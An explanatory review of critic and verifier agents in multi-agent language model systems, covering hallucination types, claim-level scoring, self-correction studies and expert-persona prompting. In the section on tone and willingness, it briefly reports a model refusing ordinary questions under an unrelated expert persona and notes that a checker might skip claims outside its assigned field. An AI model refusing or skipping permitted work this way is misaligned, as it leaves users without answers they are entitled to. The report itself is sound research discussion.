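# Critic and verifier roles in multi-agent language model systems, and their effect on factual accuracy

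## Roles, agents and factual errors

A multi-agent language model system divides a task among several agents, each of which is a language model running under its own instructions. In a system that writes briefings, one agent might collect material and another write the draft, while a third, the critic, looks for faults in the draft and a fourth, the verifier, decides whether each statement is true. Developers add critics and verifiers because language models state false things fluently, and editors recommend a second reading to catch errors in human writing. It is an open question whether this also works for models, since the checker is often a copy of the model that made the mistake.

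### Agents and system prompts

A large language model takes in text and produces a continuation. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes the bare model as a stateless response generator, which keeps no memory between calls and cannot act on anything outside itself. Software turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. On each turn, the software gathers the latest input and any relevant stored notes, the model reasons and picks an action, a tool such as a search engine carries out the action, and the result goes into memory for the next turn. The simplest agents need only a model, a set of instructions and some view of the conversation so far.

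The instructions are usually in a system prompt, text that the developer places before the conversation and that applies throughout it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a minimal example in its documentation, where the system prompt is "Respond only in Spanish" and the user's message is a greeting in English.

In *CAMEL*, an early framework for role-playing agents, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) write an agent as F^P, where F is a language model and P is the system prompt passed to it. Their two agents, an "assistant" and a "user", have separate prompts. The notation allows each agent to use a different model but doesn't require it, since one model with two prompts makes two agents.

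In practice, agents with different roles commonly share the same model configuration. A tutorial for AG2, a descendant of the AutoGen framework described below, is one example. *Perform Research with Multi-Agent Group Chat* sets up a planner, an engineer, a scientist and a critic with the same model configuration, and they differ only in name and system prompt.

Copies of a model can also be given different context. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can pass a side task from a conversation to a "subagent". According to Anthropic, each subagent has its own system prompt and context window (the text a model can read at one time), and by default it runs on the same model as the conversation that started it. Where unbiased analysis matters, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends asking for a subagent that has not been given the earlier discussion.

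Two copies of a model share every parameter, so if one has firmly learned the wrong date for a battle, the other has too. A stern instruction or a fresh context won't correct what was learned, but they can change whether the second copy looks the date up and whether it has the first copy's answer in its context when it does.

### Role, persona, critic, verifier

An agent's role is its function in the system, while its persona is the identity it is told to adopt. The prompt "Compare every date in this draft with the attached timeline" assigns only a role. "You are a sceptical fact-checker with twenty years on a newspaper" assigns a persona without specifying the agent's task.

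Real prompts often combine persona and role. Li and colleagues tell their assistant never to forget that it is, for example, a Python programmer, and then tell it to solve one instruction at a time. In *MetaGPT*, a framework that imitates a software company, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) give every agent a name, a profile, a goal and constraints. The name is purely persona, while the goal and constraints belong to the role. They also give the agents different tools, so the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code, which are abilities that a change of name would not provide.

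Vendors also use role terms inconsistently. Anthropic introduced subagents in 2025 as "pre-configured AI personalities", but now describes them by the tasks they handle. In its prompting guide, Anthropic uses "role prompting" for instructions that make the model a "virtual domain expert", and claims that the technique can improve accuracy in work such as legal analysis. A test of that claim has to vary the identity and the task separately to show which one caused any improvement.

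A critic describes faults in words, while a verifier returns a verdict. AG2's tutorial instructs its critic to "Double check plan, claims, code from other agents and provide feedback" and to check that the plan includes verifiable information such as source URLs. A verifier's prompt might read, "For each numbered statement, answer SUPPORTED or NOT SUPPORTED by the attached article." Another agent has to interpret the critic's remarks and act on them, whereas a program can count the verifier's verdicts or use them to block a draft. A verifier need not be a language model. It can be a test suite that passes or fails a piece of code.

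The word "critic" has a loose meaning in published systems. Li and colleagues' optional critic can either give feedback or choose among other agents' proposals, and choosing is closer to giving a verdict.

### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that a model states as fact. The term used to be narrower. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats it as the opposite of faithfulness to a source, so a summary contains a hallucination if it departs from the article, even if what it says is true. That definition no longer sufficed once people began asking chatbots open questions, with no article to check the answers against. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into two types, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same division.

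A factuality error is a claim that conflicts with established knowledge or has no basis in it. Huang and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a model's answer about Thomas Edison's contributions credits him with the first practical telephone, which was Alexander Graham Bell's. In the second, a model outputs the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which no evidence exists.

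A faithfulness error is a claim that conflicts with the source the model received or with the rest of the model's own text. Huang and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. In the second, an algebra solution correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3.

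Factuality errors and faithfulness errors can occur separately. A summary that accurately repeats a mistake in its source is faithful but factually wrong, and a verifier that has only the source to check against will pass it. The same verifier will flag a summary that adds a true detail missing from the source, because the addition is unfaithful even though it is correct.

Researchers have not settled on one way to classify hallucinations, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping schemes in use. Huang and colleagues, for instance, classify a reply as unfaithful if a user asks the model to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and it answers that the capital is Paris. The reply fails to follow the instruction but contains no false claim, so a count of false claims will miss the error.

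### Counting false claims

Counting factual errors requires a unit smaller than a sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences written by the 2023 version of ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. The paper therefore breaks each text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. "Atomic claims" is a better name, since many of them turn out to be false.

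Scoring then takes two steps, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, labels generation and validation: extract the claims, then check each one against a chosen body of knowledge. For a text y with the set of claims A_y and a knowledge source C, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not, so f(y) is the share of claims the source supports. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, excluding refusals. The hallucination rate of a text is the number of unsupported claims divided by the total number of claims. This equals 1 − f(y) as long as every claim is either supported or unsupported.

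Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. One group of annotators reviewed and corrected a machine-made split of the texts into claims, and another group checked the claims against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. These systems are long out of date, but the pattern of their errors is useful. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure, and all three systems were less accurate in the later parts of a biography than in the opening.

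Subtracting such a score from 100 overstates the hallucination rate in this study, because the annotators had a third label, "irrelevant", and claims with that label also lower the score. By the published label counts, about 12% of the claims in PerplexityAI's answers were unsupported, whereas subtraction gives 28.5%. Much of the difference was off-topic material copied from search results. For ChatGPT the two figures are 32% and 42%, but most of its irrelevant claims depended on an earlier claim that was itself unsupported, so one could defend either number. Two studies that both report a "hallucination rate" may have counted irrelevant claims differently.

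Min and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the score. "Supported" means supported by Wikipedia, which has gaps and mistakes. Every claim counts equally, however trivial. The score also measures only precision, so a biography with three safe facts gets 100%, while one with forty claims, two of them wrong, gets 95%, though most readers would learn more from the second. A reviser can therefore improve the score by deleting claims.

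### Right answers on false grounds

Many studies of multi-agent systems do not count claims. They grade the final answer, which is natural for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The two measures can disagree badly, as an invented example makes plain. Suppose someone asks whether the Brooklyn Bridge is older than the Golden Gate Bridge, and the writer agent produces a paragraph with these ten claims:

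| | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Brooklyn Bridge crosses the East River. | true |
| 2 | It links Manhattan with Brooklyn. | true |
| 3 | John Roebling designed it. | true |
| 4 | It opened in 1893. | false (1883) |
| 5 | The Golden Gate Bridge stands at the entrance to San Francisco Bay. | true |
| 6 | Joseph Strauss was its chief engineer. | true |
| 7 | It opened in 1947. | false (1937) |
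| 8 | Its colour is International Orange. | true |
| 9 | Its main span is 2,400 metres long. | false (1,280 metres) |
| 10 | The Brooklyn Bridge is therefore the older of the two. | true |

This paragraph gets full marks on a benchmark that grades the answer, even though its hallucination rate is 30%. The conclusion in claim 10 rests entirely on the dates in claims 4 and 7. Both dates are ten years too late, but the conclusion is still correct because it depends only on their order. Claim 9 is also wrong, and it adds as much to the hallucination rate as either date does, although it plays no part in the argument.

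If a verifier catches all three errors and a reviser corrects them, the hallucination rate drops from 30% to zero, but the accuracy score does not change. Conversely, a paragraph with nine true claims and the wrong conclusion has a hallucination rate of only 10% but scores zero for accuracy. Results on a mathematics benchmark, whether they improve or stay flat, are therefore weak evidence of whether a checking agent removes false statements from prose.

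### From role-play to routine cross-checking

Frameworks that assign roles to agents spread in 2023. In their survey, Qi and colleagues present the usual argument for them, which is that a single agent with a large task runs into conflicts over its instructions, limited context and objectives, while separate agents can each take one part. But they also note that a fact hallucinated by one agent can pass to the next and cause failures whose origin is hard to trace.

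Li and colleagues built CAMEL to let agents converse without a human, not to check facts. A person supplies an idea, such as a stock-trading bot, and picks two roles. One agent, as a stock trader, gives instructions and the other, as a Python programmer, carries them out until the trader declares the task finished. In early trials, the agents swapped roles, repeated instructions back to each other or got stuck in endless message loops.

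In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a general toolkit in which an agent may draw on a model, a human or a tool. They listed validating outputs among the roles a developer could set up, and cited work on debate between agents by Du and colleagues (2023) as a reason to hope for better factuality.

MetaGPT targeted hallucination more directly. To prevent "cascading hallucinations" in chains of models, Hong and colleagues had five agents (product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer) pass each other structured documents instead of chatting. In early versions, the review step missed errors, which they attributed to hallucination. They then had the engineer agent run its code against tests, with up to three retries, instead of relying on a model's opinion of the code. They credit this change with a gain of 5.4 percentage points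 on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. MBPP tests whether programs work, so the gain doesn't show whether the method reduces false claims in prose.

Some commercial products now include checking agents. Google's coding agent Jules has had a critic since August 2025. According to *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025), the critic adversarially reviews every proposed change before the user sees it.

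People also do the cross-checking by hand. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports on a survey by the research firm GWI, which found British business leaders using one AI to fact-check another. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026), a survey of more than 100 business users, found that the most common check was putting the same question to a different AI, which 37% had done in the previous 30 days, while 23% had recalculated the figures from the source data. Databox also gave respondents a summary with three planted errors. Those who habitually went back to the data caught nearly three times as many errors as those who asked a second AI. The checking method alone may not explain this gap, because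 the sample is small, Databox sells software that connects AI to company data, and people who recalculate figures are probably more careful readers to begin with.

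## The cycle of drafting, checking and revising

In a multi-agent system, agents do the checking and revising that people would otherwise do by hand. A writer produces a draft, a checker (a critic or a verifier) looks for faults, a reviser rewrites the draft, and software decides whether to repeat the cycle. False claims survive if the checker misses them or the reviser fails to correct them. The cycle can also introduce errors if the checker objects to a true claim and the reviser replaces it with a false one.

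### One round, step by step

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the loop as a short algorithm. With separate agents it runs like this:

1. The writer receives the task and returns a draft.
2. The checker receives the task and the latest draft, and returns a list of faults or a verdict on each claim.
3. The software applies a stopping rule to the checker's output and the number of rounds so far. If the rule's condition holds, the latest draft becomes the final text.
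4. Otherwise the reviser receives the task, the draft and the criticism, and returns a new draft, which goes back to step 2.

In Self-Refine, one model drafted, criticized and revised the text, using a different prompt for each task, for at most four rounds. The revision prompt also included every earlier draft and its criticism, to help the model avoid repeating mistakes.

The checker's prompt contained examples of criticism that pointed to a particular phrase and proposed a fix. Such specific criticism helped much more on some tasks than on others. ChatGPT scored 43.2 at reversing the sentiment of a text with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and zero with none. At making code run faster, it scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 in the same three conditions.

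In *The Monday Morning Agent*, an O'Reilly article, Ismay and Smith (2026) use the same division of labour to test a common claim about football, with one agent as analyst and a second checking the analysis. The checker reviews the numbers, the wording, the limits of scope and evidence it can inspect, and revisions follow explicit rules. Some of the mistakes it finds distort the meaning of a result even though every count behind it is correct.

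For example, an analyst might correctly count that home teams won 60 of 100 games in one season, then write that home teams have always had the advantage. A verifier that only recounts the games would pass the sentence. The fix is to narrow the claim to that season, so the reviser needs feedback that explains the error as well as flagging the sentence.

### The share of false claims after a round

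Suppose a share *e* of the claims in a draft is false. The checker flags a false claim with probability *c*, the catch rate, and the reviser then repairs it with probability *r*. A false claim therefore becomes true with probability *cr* and stays false with probability 1 − *cr*.

The checker also flags a true claim with probability *f*, the false-alarm rate. After a false alarm, the reviser turns the true claim into a false one with probability *d*, so a true claim goes bad with probability *fd*. Adding the false claims that survive to the true claims that go bad gives the new share:

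$$e' = e(1 - cr) + (1 - e)fd$$

The formula assumes that the reviser leaves unflagged claims alone and adds no new ones. Real revisers sometimes change unflagged claims or add new ones, so the formula probably overstates the benefit of the loop slightly.

The two cases below are illustrations with made-up rates. Each starts from a draft of 100 claims, ten of them false.

| | Strong loop | Weak loop |
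|---|---|---|
| Catch rate *c* | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Repair rate *r* | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| False-alarm rate *f* | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance *d* of spoiling a true claim after a false alarm | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| False claims that survive, out of 10 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| True claims that go bad, out of 90 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| New share of false claims | 0.071 | 0.129 |

The strong loop cuts the share of false claims from 10% to 7.1%, while the weak loop raises it to 12.9%. The weak checker still catches half of the errors, so it would seem helpful to anyone who looked only at its catches. Even the strong checker flags more true claims (nine) than false ones (seven), because there are nine times as many true claims to begin with.

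A round lowers the share of false claims when *ecr* is greater than (1 − *e*)*fd*. Solving for *e* gives the break-even condition:

$$e > \frac{fd}{cr + fd}$$

The threshold is 5.1% for the strong loop and 19.4% for the weak loop. So the same checker and reviser that improve a poor draft can damage a good one. If a better writer brought the initial share down to 3%, one round of the strong loop would raise it to 4.2%.

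If the four rates stay constant, repeated rounds also move the error share towards the threshold. The strong loop lowers it from 10% to 7.1%, then 5.9%, then 5.4%, approaching 5.1%. The weak loop raises it towards 19.4%. In practice, the rates will probably get worse with each round, because the remaining errors are the ones the checker has already missed. This is one reason to have a stopping rule.

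### Deleting the flagged claims

A reviser can also simply delete whatever the checker flags. Deletion needs no repair skill and cannot turn a true claim into a false one. The share of false claims among those that remain is

$$e'_{\text{del}} = \frac{e(1 - c)}{e(1 - c) + (1 - e)(1 - f)}$$

With the strong checker, three false claims and 81 true ones remain, so the false share falls to about 3.6%, half the share left after repair. However, the draft loses nine of its 90 true claims. With the weak checker, the false share falls to 6.5%, whereas repair would have raised it, but the draft loses 18 true claims.

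Deleting flagged claims lowers the share of claims that are false whenever the checker flags false claims at a higher rate than true ones (*c* > *f*). This condition is much easier to meet than the one for repair, and it doesn't depend on how good the draft is.

The loss matters when the rest of the text depends on the deleted claims. A biography can omit a doubtful middle name without harm. In the earlier example of the two bridges, deleting both opening dates would remove two false claims but leave the conclusion about which bridge is older unsupported.

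### Finding an error and repairing it

Most research on the loop concerns self-correction, in which one model writes, checks and revises. Researchers call self-correction intrinsic when the model gets no outside information, such as search results or program output. They have mostly studied it on tasks with a single right answer, so *e* becomes the share of wrong answers, and the results are about accuracy rather than hallucinated claims.

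Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses the same formula with different terms. The "recovery rate" is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and corresponds to *cr*. The "harm rate" is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong, and corresponds to *fd*.

In early work, Madaan and colleagues reported gains from the loop on nearly every task they tried. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's dialogue responses 74.6% of the time with the loop and 25.4% without it. Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4's score rising only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. It can therefore have caught at most about a quarter of its errors. The gains in mathematics exceeded five points when an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong.

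Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction without external feedback in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

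Earlier work had reported gains on the same benchmarks, and Huang, Chen and colleagues traced the difference to the earlier loops' use of the answer key to decide when to stop. When they used the answer key in the same way, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%. With an answer key, right answers never reach the reviser, so the false-alarm rate is zero and losses under the formula are then zero too.

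"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" attributes one of Self-Refine's reported gains to a better prompt rather than to the loop. The task was to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but the writer's prompt did not make clear that all of them were required. The checker's prompt did mention missing concepts, and the loop raised the reported score from 44.0 to 67.0. When the writer's prompt stated the requirement, a single call scored 81.8, and adding the loop lowered the score to 75.1. Any comparison between a loop and a single agent should give the single agent the full instructions.

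These results do not show whether the checker or the reviser is at fault. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two jobs separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple problems, such as sorting words alphabetically, and recorded where the first mistake occurred. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none only 52.9% of the time. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks they labelled.

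Correcting mistakes went better than finding them. The researchers gave PaLM 2, which had written the solutions, the true location of the first mistake and had it redo the solution from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step also corrected some (20% rather than 44% on the best task), so part of the gain came from retrying. But knowing the location clearly helped, which suggests that finding errors was the main bottleneck.

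Even with perfect error locations, the loop made up to 11% of the right answers wrong. This happened because some solutions had reached the right answer despite a wrong step, and redoing that step sometimes led to a wrong answer. In an example from Tyen and colleagues, on a task about tracking shuffled objects, the loop corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and made 6.7% of right answers wrong. At those rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. By the break-even condition, the loop lowers accuracy if the model already gets more than about 87% of answers right.

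Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured how often the checker accepts wrong solutions and how often it rejects right ones. They ran GPT-4 in a loop of up to 15 rounds on puzzles that a simple program can check, and compared GPT-4's verdicts on proposed solutions with the program's. In the table, the catch rate is the share of wrong solutions that GPT-4 rejected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right solutions it rejected. The last three columns give the share of puzzles solved.

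| Puzzle | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Single attempt | Loop, GPT-4 checks | Loop, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (arithmetic) | 89.6% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 93.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld (planning) | 81.4% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld (the same, disguised) | 99.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 caught 93.5% of wrong answers, but it rejected correct ones slightly more often, so its verdicts were useless. A study that reports only how many errors a checker caught cannot rule out that the checker rejects nearly everything, as GPT-4 did here. Blocksworld was the only puzzle on which GPT-4's own checking improved the result, and it was also the one with the lowest false-alarm rate.

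Stechly and colleagues then removed the criticism, asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times and having the program pick out a correct answer if one appeared. This worked about as well as telling GPT-4 only that its answer was wrong, solving 40% of the graph colourings compared with 38%. They conclude that a reliable verdict matters more than the content of the criticism. That is fair for three of the four puzzles, but in Blocksworld, GPT-4 succeeded 87% of the time when the program named the first error in its plan, compared with 68% for repeated guessing.

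### Retests on newer models

The models in those studies are now very old. Newer models often do benefit from checking their own work, though how much depends on the task and the model's initial ability.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* asked models to locate a mistake given only the problem and the faulty solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) also gave them the reference solution, and they still struggled. However, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, found significant gains in overall accuracy both with and without external resources, especially on complex tasks. The methods that used external resources were more stable.

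The clearest change appears in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on several tasks without outside feedback. One task was Boolean satisfiability, which asks for a set of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. Like graph colouring, it is hard to solve and easy to check. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. GPT-4 had rejected almost every right answer to a problem of this kind, so models seem to have since learned to check answers against explicit rules.

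The gains were smaller where answers are harder to check. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate the sub-tasks of a reasoning benchmark for how easily a solver could verify an answer, and the ratings correlated with the average gain from self-correction (a rank correlation of 0.65). On a multiple-choice set of expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Revision overturned 77% of its right answers and fixed only 12% of its wrong ones, so the model was probably replacing one guess with another. Accuracy still rose because the model had so few right answers to lose.

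Zhang's retest covers 29 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, some of them trained for step-by-step reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 model settings on GSM8K, 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference, and 20 of 28 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The BoolQ result is a poor sign for fact-checking without outside help, because BoolQ is the closest of the three to checking a claim against a source.

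Results for two models on BoolQ show why the harm rate matters. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and Olmo-3.1-32B only 20.7%, yet Llama's accuracy fell by 1.1 points while Olmo's rose by 1.7. This happened because Llama changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 1.4% for Olmo. At Llama's rates of recovery and harm, revision raises accuracy only if more than 13% of the first answers are wrong, and fewer than 11% were.

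Reasoning models show the same trade-off. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on GSM8K. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at about 92% and ended slightly lower, correcting 27 errors and introducing 31, although many of its reasoning traces hit a length limit before they finished. Zhang also tested five revision instructions with 11 models on BoolQ, holding their first answers fixed. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it the least, and pushing the models harder to change their answers introduced more errors than it corrected.

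None of these retests measures false claims in long texts. Stav and colleagues explicitly exclude long-form writing and summarisation, and Zhang's three tasks all have short answers. A checker has many more chances to raise a false alarm in a long text. Tyen and colleagues found a similar effect on a smaller scale, where models that checked a solution step by step were much worse at recognising a flawless one than models that judged it whole. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of true claims and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in more than 98% of texts made up of forty true claims.

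## What a role or persona instruction changes

Developers often begin a checking agent's prompt with a phrase like "You are an expert fact-checker". Even with the same model, evidence and task, the phrase could change which facts the agent can recall, what it does, or how it talks, including how readily it objects.

If a role or persona instruction improved an agent's knowledge, the agent would answer more questions correctly from memory. A change in behaviour would appear in its actions, such as how often it searches and which claims it chooses to check. A change in style could make the agent sound more learned or object more often without improving its objections.

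Extra objections can make a draft less accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sterner persona raises a checker's catch rate from 50% to 70% and its false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%. If 10% of a draft's claims are false, and the reviser is the one from the strong loop described earlier, the share of false claims after revision is 8.7% with the mild checker and 12.5% with the stern one.

### Expert personas on factual questions

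Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested 162 personas, from lawyer to mother, on models from four open-weight families in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023, later extended to newer models). The 2,410 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to natural science. No persona did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Personas that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than those that didn't.

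Picking the best persona for each question after the fact raised accuracy, but methods for predicting the best one often did no better than a random choice. With 162 attempts at a four-option question, one per persona, at least one will often be right by luck. The accuracy gain is therefore poor evidence that different personas give a model access to different knowledge.

Vendors continued to recommend personas. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) cite guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and test the advice on six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 198 doctoral-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt.

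On the science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain came when Gemini 2.5 Flash played a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and that gain is hard to attribute to added knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from any expert persona, and nine comparisons showed significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved under all five expert personas, including by 8.9 percentage points with the engineering expert. Toddler and layperson personas often lowered accuracy, so it is easier to make a model perform worse with a persona than better.

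Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, came closest to testing the phrase "expert fact-checker". They ran nine open-weight models on 27 tasks, with an expert persona matched to each task. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the prompt was "You are an expert in fact-checking". Across all the tasks, the hand-written expert personas had no significant effect on average.

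Another set of personas in the same study did help. A language model read each question and wrote an expert persona to suit it, at a chosen level of detail, such as "an expert in Minoan civilization" instead of "an expert in history". The more specialised personas produced small but significant average gains, with each step up in specialisation adding about 0.8 points. A persona written this way also indicates the question's topic to the answering model, so some of the gain may come from that hint, and a plain note of the topic might have done as well.

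Irrelevant persona details had the largest effects in the study. Giving a model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case, though this figure reflects the most harmful of twelve names or six colours for each task. Irrelevant details also lowered accuracy on average, and larger models were no more robust to them. Frameworks such as MetaGPT add this kind of detail by naming their agents. Telling models to ignore irrelevant attributes, or having them answer first and adopt the persona afterwards, helped only models with 70 billion parameters or more.

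The worst results for personas come from *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026). Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a minimal one, such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens (roughly a long paragraph). The loss varied widely between models. With expert prompts, Mistral-7B dropped from 59.8% to 58.4% and Llama-3.1-8B from 68.4% to 46.3%.

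Llama probably retained its knowledge despite the drop in accuracy. Its score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. The persona for those questions described a highly capable and helpful assistant, so it did not suggest ignorance. Hu and colleagues scored the test by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, without letting it write anything. A long preamble could easily disturb those probabilities without affecting the model's knowledge.

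### Where the studies agree and differ

None of the four studies found a fixed expert persona that reliably makes models more accurate. They disagree about whether such a persona does harm, and differences in method explain much of this. Hu and colleagues tested mostly models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and took answers from the probabilities the models assigned to each answer letter, while *Playing Pretend* included much stronger models that wrote out their answers. The control prompt in *Playing Pretend* also called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the comparison may understate the effect of adding "world-class expert" to a prompt with no persona. The positive results in *Principled Personas* come mainly from personas that carry information about the question.

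All four studies gave personas to agents that answer questions, whereas a verifier judges an answer that someone else wrote. Hu and colleagues did write a critic persona, an "incisive critical analyst" who flags unsupported claims, but they scored it on the same tests as the other personas, not on finding faults in a draft. So there is good evidence that calling a model an "expert fact-checker" won't give it a date it doesn't know, but very little about how the label affects its catch rate or false-alarm rate.

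### Tone and willingness

Personas have clearer effects on style than on accuracy. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the answers blind on a five-point scale. When software chose a suitable expert from 38 detailed role prompts, the grade for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 without a persona to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy fell slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01. A simple "You are an expert economist" prompt did not change accuracy.

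Answers under the detailed prompts were longer and had more caveats and specialist terms. A reader, or a reviser agent deciding whether to accept a criticism, could take them to be better informed.

A persona can also change whether an agent does what it is asked. Hu and colleagues found that a "safety monitor" persona raised the rate at which models refused manipulative requests from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark. Personas can also cause unwarranted refusals. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert persona from an unrelated field, it declined to answer in about 10.6 of every 25 trials, usually on the ground that it lacked the expertise. A checker told it is a physicist might likewise skip the economic claims in a draft.

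An agent given a role such as Skeptic in a debate with other agents is expected to disagree, so it may object to true claims as well as false ones.

### Roles inside a team

Even if personas add no knowledge, they might help a team by making its members behave differently. Riedl (2025) tested this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* with a guessing game. Ten agents each pick a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings above and below the target.

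Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules of the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as Andrej, a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess. Personas made the agents differ in stable ways, and some agents gave their invented backgrounds as reasons, including one that cited its experience of "corraling cattle". But the success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

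Only the instruction to think about the other agents produced groups whose members' guesses jointly predicted how the group would do next, which Riedl treats as a sign of coordination. There was weak evidence that this helped the groups win. In a repeat with other models, the more capable ones succeeded more often with personas than without. The experiment compares having a persona with having none, so it can't show whether any particular background helped, and none of the backgrounds had much to do with guessing numbers. The results suggest that agents can come to differ from one another without helping each other.

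*ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives roles from what agents do. Its system records teams of agents as they search documents and answer questions that require several facts. It describes each turn with 30 numbers, including how often the agent has searched, how late it speaks and whether it has found relevant evidence. It then groups turns that tend to lead to similar actions and results, writes a role instruction for each group, and trains the model with these roles in place. On one benchmark, MuSiQue, the roles were a Researcher, an Analyst and a Verifier.

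Liu and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives. The figures are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct answer, so they measure accuracy rather than hallucinated claims.

| System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with search | 16.5 | 36.5 |
| Three agents, no roles | 20.0 | 38.0 |
| Three agents, hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 |
| Three agents, random role prompts | 16.5 | 36.0 |
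| Three agents, learned roles assigned wrongly | 8.5 | 42.3 |
| Three agents, learned roles | 31.5 | 49.0 |

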